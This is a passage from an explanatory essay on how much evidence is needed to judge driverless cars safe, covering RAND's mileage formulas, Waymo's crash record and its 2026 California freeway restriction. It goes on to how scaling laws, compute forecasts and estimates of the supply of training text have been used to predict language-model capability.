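For the same reason, a safer car's death rate is harder to measure. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes 96 deaths whatever the rate is, so a fleet that kills half as often has to drive twice as far, almost 18 billion miles. By contrast, showing that cars are safer than human drivers gets easier as the gap between them grows. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, it would take 215 billion miles, a total that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

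None of these formulas includes a term for learning, so the 275 million miles would be the same whether the software had been trained on a thousand miles or ten billion. Ideally, the software would not learn during the test, because the results would then combine different versions of the car.

### Software updates and the size of the fleet

Developers update their software during testing. Kalra and Paddock point out in the journal version of their paper that fixing faults may increase the mileage needed to prove a car safe, because the technology will have changed. Under a strict reading of their formula, the count restarts at every significant update.

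Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest one reason why miles driven before a software change might still count. A car can have a simple, separate safety system that stops it when something goes wrong. If that system prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay about the same while the learned part of the software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, and they treat thorough retraining or a move to another country as changing the failure rate.

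The size of RAND's hypothetical fleet has also drawn criticism. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how to show that a car is safe enough before it goes into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars could supply the evidence much sooner, but someone would have to approve the fleet before that evidence existed.

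Tesla's supervised fleet covers 8.8 billion miles in about ten months at its April 2026 pace, but with a driver ready to step in.

Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a developer who has too little evidence under ideal conditions certainly has too little under real ones.

### Other statistical models

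RAND's method uses only the driving record as evidence. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody puts a car on the road without some prior reason to think it safe, such as simulations and checks of its emergency systems. Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability and updates it as evidence comes in.

Suppose that assessors begin with a probability θ that the car has met an ambitious goal, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than people's. The method then assumes the worst about everything they haven't specified, including that a car which missed the goal is only just too dangerous. If p is the human death rate, and a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, the probability that the car is safe enough after n miles without a death is roughly

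θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^n)

If θ is 90 percent, confidence reaches 95 percent after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. It takes about 270 million miles if θ is 50 percent, and about 470 million if θ is 10 percent. Someone who was 95 percent sure at the start needs no miles. The choice of θ therefore matters as much as the driving, and a θ of 90 percent would need a lot of support, because it means starting out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people.

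The method can also require more driving than RAND's. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies an earlier version to a fleet with 43 deaths, the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles if the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers. In that case, the method requires more than 5 billion miles because it makes no optimistic assumptions about the car.

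Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that proving a driverless car safe typically takes only millions of miles. RAND's larger totals rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of deaths. Young instead uses a method suited to zero to ten fatal crashes. For a fleet with no deaths, using the 2013 American death rate, this method gives about 210 million miles, not far from RAND's 275 million.

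Most of the apparent disagreement arises because Young and RAND consider different improvements over human drivers. Young has in mind cars that hardly ever kill anyone, while RAND's estimate of billions of miles is for cars that are 20 percent safer than people. Over such distances, those cars would be involved in dozens of deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work well. The required distance also depends on how safe human drivers already are. Young's method requires 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, where human drivers kill few people.

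### What Waymo had when it started

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In a paper from that year, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Its first trials with nobody at the wheel came earlier, when it had driven fewer miles.

Twenty million miles is about 7 percent of RAND's minimum for deaths, so Waymo could not have proved from mileage that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. It is also one five-hundredth of the ten billion miles that Musk later called necessary for training. If simulated miles are included, Waymo began with almost exactly ten billion, but simulated miles are a different kind of data because developers can replay a rare event thousands of times and can leave out events they haven't thought of. Waymo also had an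 easier task, because its taxis keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), while Musk was writing about self-driving in general.

Waymo checks every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the service operates, rather than treating mileage as the test of readiness. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. When it expands to a new city, it runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads.

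Some of the evidence comes from simulated emergencies. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger, a harder standard than the average motorist. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

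Such tests can cover dangers that a fleet would meet only once in many millions of miles. Their weakness is that Waymo decides which situations to simulate and what counts as passing. Driving among the public checks those decisions, but only after the release.

### The record after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same places.

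| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

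Evidence on injuries came early, as RAND's table would suggest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles without a driver.

Waymo's researchers did much of this work themselves, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

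The results varied between cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes, whereas Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Waymo's weighting of busy areas may also contribute to the gap. In Austin, the cars crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers, but they had driven few miles there.

IIHS concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It was more critical of the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

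*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that even crash rates per mile can mislead if the two sets of drivers being compared drove in different places, on different types of road or in different conditions. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day and that its results don't cover driving in snow. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

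### About three deaths at the human rate

Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it matched human drivers. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At roughly five miles a ride, it would have needed more than 20 years to drive that far. But the fleet grew, and Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026.

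At the human death rate that RAND used, the expected number of deaths over Waymo's total is

271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5.2 percent chance of no deaths over that distance and a 21 percent chance of at most one. Even a record of no deaths would therefore fall just short of 95 percent confidence. When RAND's formula is extended to allow for deaths, the minimum distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to 435 million with one, 578 million with two and 711 million with three.

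Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the cars very probably have fewer of these crashes than human drivers would.

Speeding and drunk driving cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo's software does neither, so it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well. But this assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, and there aren't enough miles to confirm that. If all three serious crashes had been fatal, the data would rule out only fatal-crash rates above about 2.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice RAND's figure for deaths with human drivers.

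The human rate is also a rough benchmark. It covers motorcycles, freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Koopman adds that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the average car, which is 12 years old, so a fair benchmark might be below 1.09 and the required mileage higher.

At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles that RAND's method requires for a precise estimate of the fatality rate. Both Waymo's software and human driving would change in that time.

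### Construction zones and police cars

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November because its cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

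Waymo had known about the problem for months. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed service later in the year.

The construction-zone incident would not have changed Waymo's published crash rates, because nothing collided and the analysis leaves out freeways. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake could have killed a worker if one had been in the closed lane.

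The three cars also show a weakness in the formula C = 1 − R^n, which treats each mile as independent of the others. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place. A fleet can therefore drive many millions of miles without trouble and then fail several times in one night, when it meets a situation the software handles badly.

A single event can also outweigh a good average. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked the person into its path. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that regulators fined Cruise for being less than truthful about the crash, and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

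Before the freeways reopen to Waymo's driverless cars, California wants evidence that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has not asked Waymo to drive a set number of miles.

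## Language models and the amount of training said to give human-level ability

California gave Waymo a list of hazards its cars must handle. There is no such agreed list for human-level use of language, so many forecasters have relied on the loss, which developers already measure. They extended a curve of loss against training until it reached a level they considered human, then read off how much more training that would take.

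A language model processes text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the loss at that point is −ln p, measured in nats. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text. Training lowers this average, and nobody has to label the data because the right answer is always the next token in the text.

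GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had a loss of about 1.73. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, was about 5.6, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing at random among five or six tokens.

### The first scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error, or loss, to its size, training data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. With the exponent for tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by 6 percent, and halving the loss takes almost 1,500 times as much data.

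The group also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number.

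The paper conjectures a data threshold of its own, a saturation point. Under the recommended recipe, data grew so slowly with compute that under the data law the loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03), where C is the compute. The compute law predicted a faster fall, as C^(−0.05). The two laws could not both hold indefinitely, and their curves met at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in written language.

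They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They also thought the crossing point was "many orders of magnitude away" in compute, but a few months later GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute they had estimated for it. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than the tenfold margin allowed, and models kept improving. The contradiction was real, but it came largely from a mistake in the training recipe.

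### What the twenty-to-one ratio divides

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found the mistake by training more than 400 models of different sizes for different lengths of time. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps that shrink on a schedule. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule length for every run, so a model measured partway through hadn't yet taken its small final steps and looked worse than it would have if its schedule had ended at that point. Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to the length of each run and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

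They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss the formula allows. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Applying the formula to three models shows what was wrong with the earlier recipe.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data |
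|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

DeepMind tested the new recipe with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but divided it differently between model size and training data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

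The famous ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from minimising the loss for a fixed budget. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to use about 1 percent less data. The best division is the one at which the gain from the first change exactly offsets the cost of the second. If A and B are the constants above N and D, and both terms have the same exponent α, this happens when

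D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from α = 0.35 and B = 2.85 × A. Compute cancels out of the equation, so the ratio is the same for any compute budget. The Chinchilla group recommended 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21 trillion for one with a trillion. Both models would be trained optimally, but the second would be far more capable. The ratio therefore doesn't specify how much training a model needs to acquire a given ability.

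The ratio isn't the best choice for most developers, because it accounts only for the cost of training. A small model costs less to run, so a company with many users gains by training one for longer than the formula recommends. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that developers had begun to train models on ten times the recommended number of tokens, with very strong results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter version on almost 1,900.

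The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that fewer are best when the data are of higher quality. *More Compute Is What You Need* suggests, from preliminary results, that performance depends mostly on total compute, however developers divide it between model size and data.

### Two million times GPT-3

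Soon after GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimated how much more compute a model of that kind would need to predict text as well as a person. The estimate is in a footnote. Branwen compared the few published figures for people and machines, guessed that GPT-3 had about twice a person's error, and halved its loss from 1.73 to 0.86. The compute law for GPT-3, with C in petaflop/s-days, then gives

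2.57 × C^(−0.048) = 0.86

C ≈ 8 billion petaflop/s-days

The estimate is 2.2 million times the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute used to train GPT-3. Branwen introduced the calculation with the words "irresponsibly extrapolate" and gave two dates for a training run of that size. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it could happen in 2027, though Branwen noted that most people expected that trend to break. If better hardware and methods halved the cost every 16 months, the run would cost a billion dollars in 2038.

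The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on what "twice the error" means. The comparisons between people and machines used perplexity, while the formula uses loss. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss only to about 1.04, and the formula then gives roughly 40,000 times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.2 million. The formula also sets no lower limit on loss. Hoffmann's group later estimated a limit near 1.69 for their own text. That figure isn't strictly comparable, because the text and the tokens differ, but if the limit is anywhere above 0.86, no amount of compute would reach Branwen's target.

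The larger problem was the figure for human performance. Branwen had called one of the estimates "highly extrapolated" and could find no human score for the kind of text in the formula. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured one in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses about the next token in web pages and saw the right answer after each guess. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, which estimated human perplexity indirectly, people also did worse than small models.

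People were at some disadvantage in this game because tokens can be fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Still, GPT-3 had very probably reached the milestone before Branwen wrote the footnote, so it needed no extra compute.

Branwen cared about text prediction because predicting as well as a person seemed to require understanding as much as a person. A model can learn spelling and common phrases from simple statistics, but to predict the last few words it still gets wrong, it has to learn that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or that a dead character won't speak again. Participants in the 2020 discussion *Where is human level on text prediction?* noted that GPT-3 plainly lacked much human knowledge and common sense. If it already predicted text better than people, then a model could match people at prediction without matching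 them at anything else.

One of them suggested that much of the uncertainty in text lies in patterns that people ignore because they have little to do with the meaning, and that a model can predict text better than people by mastering those patterns. The later measurements fit this explanation. They mean that human-level loss is not a sign of human-level ability, though they don't refute the weaker idea that lower loss brings more understanding.

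Other people repeated the number without its caveats. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Hage used the figure of 2.2 million times the compute for text prediction as the basis for "a realistic prediction" of artificial general intelligence in the late 2030s.

### From loss to test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden avoided the problem of human loss by forecasting test scores. OpenAI had published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models on tasks such as translation, answering questions and choosing the right ending for a story. Finnveden grouped the tasks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that zero meant guessing and one meant the best possible result. He plotted the scores against loss, fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan's laws to estimate the compute needed to reach lower losses.

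He plotted against loss rather than model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed under the rules of the time. This made the small models look unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have underestimated the benefit of larger models.

Finnveden concluded that scores near the maximum would require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about a billion dollars. He thought developers would more likely than not reach those scores through scaling alone with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute. He expected better methods to lower these requirements, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred within five years.

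In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4 to the graph. OpenAI had published comparable scores on only four of the tests. GPT-4 did better than the trend on school science questions, worse on two tests of reading and common sense, and as expected on the fourth, so its average was on the trend line. By then he had replaced Kaplan's laws with Hoffmann's, so the result supports the link between loss and scores more than it supports his original compute figures.

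Those figures were too high. GPT-4 scored above 95 percent on two of the four tests, and an outside estimate puts its training at about 60 times GPT-3's compute. Hoffmann's recipe accounts for part of the difference. A commenter on Finnveden's 2022 update, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, judged by eye that Hoffmann's recipe would achieve with 10^25 FLOP the same performance as the old recipe with 10^27. That improvement is within the range Finnveden had allowed for better methods.

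His best guess in 2020 was also that a model scoring near the top of these tests would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, and GPT-4 fitted that description.

Others expected less from scale. The unfinished essay *larger language models may disappoint you* wrongly predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their gains in abstract reasoning. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, supports Finnveden's approach. Across 36 model sizes and a 100,000-fold range of compute, overall scores rose fairly smoothly along an S-shaped curve, though scores on individual tests can jump.

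OpenAI made the most precise forecast of this kind. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor to results from smaller models, which were trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes in what a model can do.

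### From the brain to training data

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No existing curve ended at that point, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from estimates of what biology had needed. One of her six hypotheses is anchored to a human lifetime of learning. She put the most weight on a family of three that combine brain size with scaling laws for neural networks.

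Cotra began with the computing that the brain seems to do, about 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that an artificial network would be ten times less efficient. From the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, somewhat fewer than the brain has synapses. Her formula for the training was

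training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation used for each second of experience, and a second of experience is the amount of material a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples a model with P parameters needs, with the constants K and α taken from experiments on much smaller models. H, which she called the effective horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

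The horizon is very short for predicting text, because each guess can be checked immediately against the next token, but it might be years for running a company. With F at 10^16 and a horizon of one second, a total of 10^31 FLOP corresponds to 10^15 examples, or about 32 million years of experience. If each of those examples takes a year instead, the total rises to about 3 × 10^38 FLOP and the experience rises to 10^15 years. Cotra's median estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

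All the assumptions behind this data threshold are explicit, and its wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty. But the calculation multiplies an uncertain estimate of the brain by scaling constants extrapolated far beyond any experiment, and by a horizon that nobody had measured. Finnveden, who used the model, was unsure whether the horizon was even a coherent quantity.

Cotra combined the six hypotheses with forecasts of spending, hardware and *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Her median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the original as a draft of more than 200 pages that probably few people had read in full, although it had already informed work on AI governance.

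Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses later data to identify which inputs were wrong. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But methods became about three times more efficient each year, while she had assumed a gain of about 30 percent. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, which is a gain of 68 percent a year. She lowered the rate because she thought progress on a transformative model would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

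The error has a large effect because it compounds. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later data imply 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Astral Codex Ten reports that a similar model with the corrected numbers gives a date of 2030.

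The essay calls Cotra's original date about twenty years too late, but transformative AI has not arrived, so this only compares her forecast with other forecasts. By the essay's account, those range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates from people who expect current methods to prove fruitless. Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve has clearly failed, and so has the narrow range she allowed for it. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those Astral Codex Ten now considers typical.

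Some of her less famous predictions did well. In 2020 she expected models with short horizons, built with techniques close to those of the time, to take over much of customer service, assistants' work and routine programming. All three are now among the most common uses of language models.

At the faster growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passes Branwen's figure of 2.2 million times GPT-3's level after a little over six years, around the middle of 2026. That is near the earlier of Branwen's two dates, but only by coincidence, since Branwen meant raw compute and a milestone that models had already reached.

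### The four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar calculation to argue that no amount of text would be enough. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives the numbers. A large model trains on roughly 10^14 bytes of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second:

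16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes

So the child has taken in about as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records another version of the comparison, in which the text comes to 10^13 bytes and the child's vision to 10^15, because each of two million nerve fibres carries ten bytes a second. In that version the child has seen fifty times as much data as the model. The conclusion stayed the same when the ratio changed from one to fifty, so it can't depend on the ratio.

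The main disagreement is about the kind of data. LeCun holds that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a system needs the redundancy of video to learn from it. In learning-curve terms, he predicts that a system trained only on text has an error floor above the human error rate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes how he has acted on this view, with a billion-dollar bet on systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every pixel.

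A count of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner needs. A participant in the discussion *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, who become fully intelligent with little or none of the visual data. Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or about 200 million by the age of 20. Chinchilla was trained on roughly 5,000 times as many.

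Scientific American reports that researchers trained a simple model on only 61 hours of footage from a camera on one small child's head, and it learned what certain nouns referred to. This supports LeCun's belief that video is a rich source of information, but it isn't evidence that a learner needs 10^14 bytes of it.

LeCun made a more specific prediction in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that even a far more powerful text-trained successor of GPT-3 would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text contains that information. Within about a year, models trained mainly on text were answering such questions correctly. They have since improved much more in subjects that people can write down, such as mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from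 that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

LeCun's broader prediction is harder to judge because leading models now train on images as well as text, so nobody is running the experiment he described. Robots still lag far behind people at everyday physical work, as he would expect. The evidence so far has gone against his argument about what text can teach about the world, but it hasn't settled whether text could ever be enough for everything a person can do.

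### Gains that took little new text

All these forecasts treated pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, as nearly the whole of training. Developers have since made large gains through work done after pretraining.

The first was instruction tuning. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI's researchers described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's own answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original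 GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

That gain came mostly from using abilities the model already had. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that similar tuning hardly changed that model's exam results, which came mainly from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved models more. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics and programming, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. As in Go, the model produced its own training material, which a count of human-written tokens leaves out.

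During this training the model also began to write much longer chains of reasoning before it answered. Using more computing while the model answers raises scores without further training. When the researchers had the model attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose to 86.7 percent.

Pretraining still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, that model reached only 47 percent. But two systems pretrained on the same text can now differ enormously in ability, so a given number of tokens or amount of pretraining compute no longer corresponds to a particular level of skill. Cotra's model didn't track how long a task AI can complete, and Astral Codex Ten describes a bend in that curve in 2024, when developers began to use long reasoning.

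People now often describe models' abilities by the length of the tasks they can do. Citing METR, a research group that tests AI systems, Astral Codex Ten reports that models in 2026 could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a day. The essay adds that METR's figures apply only imperfectly to real life.

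## Forecasts that language models would run out of text

Some forecasters have named an amount of training data at which text would run out and progress would slow. The Chinchilla results supported this concern, because developers who follow that recipe have to increase training text in proportion to model size. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) cites an early estimate that high-quality text would run out with a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would need about 2.2 trillion tokens. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on almost seven times as many.

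### Nine trillion words of good text

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made a more careful forecast. They estimated how much text exists and how fast training sets were growing, then calculated when the largest training set would match the supply.

For text of any quality, they combined five estimates into a range of about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words. The lowest of the five was 96 trillion words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the highest was 146 quadrillion words of speech that people could in theory record.

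Developers preferred text that had passed some check, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had recommended. The group estimated the amount of text in digitised books, papers and public computer code, and assumed these sources would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a 90 percent interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They expected this stock to grow by only 4 or 5 percent a year.

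The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and sizes had been doubling every 15.8 months. A rough version of the forecast needs only these numbers:

log₂(9 / 2) ≈ 2.17 doublings

2.17 × 15.8 ≈ 34 months

which ends in August 2025. The group's full model treated the inputs as ranges and gave somewhat earlier dates. They also made a second projection from the compute they expected developers to have, using Hoffmann's result that the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute.

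| Kind of data | Median date, from past growth of training sets | Median date, from expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 | early 2024 |
| Low-quality text | 2032 | 2040 |
| Images | 2046 | 2038 |

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast in their paper's abstract that high-quality text would run out, "likely before 2026". In a summary of the work, *Will we run out of ML data?*, they call their assumptions "unrealistic", because they assumed that current trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20 percent, based on a poll of some of their colleagues.

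### From 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

In 2024 the group raised its estimate of the usable stock of text to 300 trillion tokens, from about 10 trillion two years earlier. The new estimate had a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Epoch AI attributes the change to two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web pages train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the estimate fivefold. The second was that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. Together, the findings increase the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

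The evidence on repetition came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and varied how often each one saw the same text. They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R / 15.4)))

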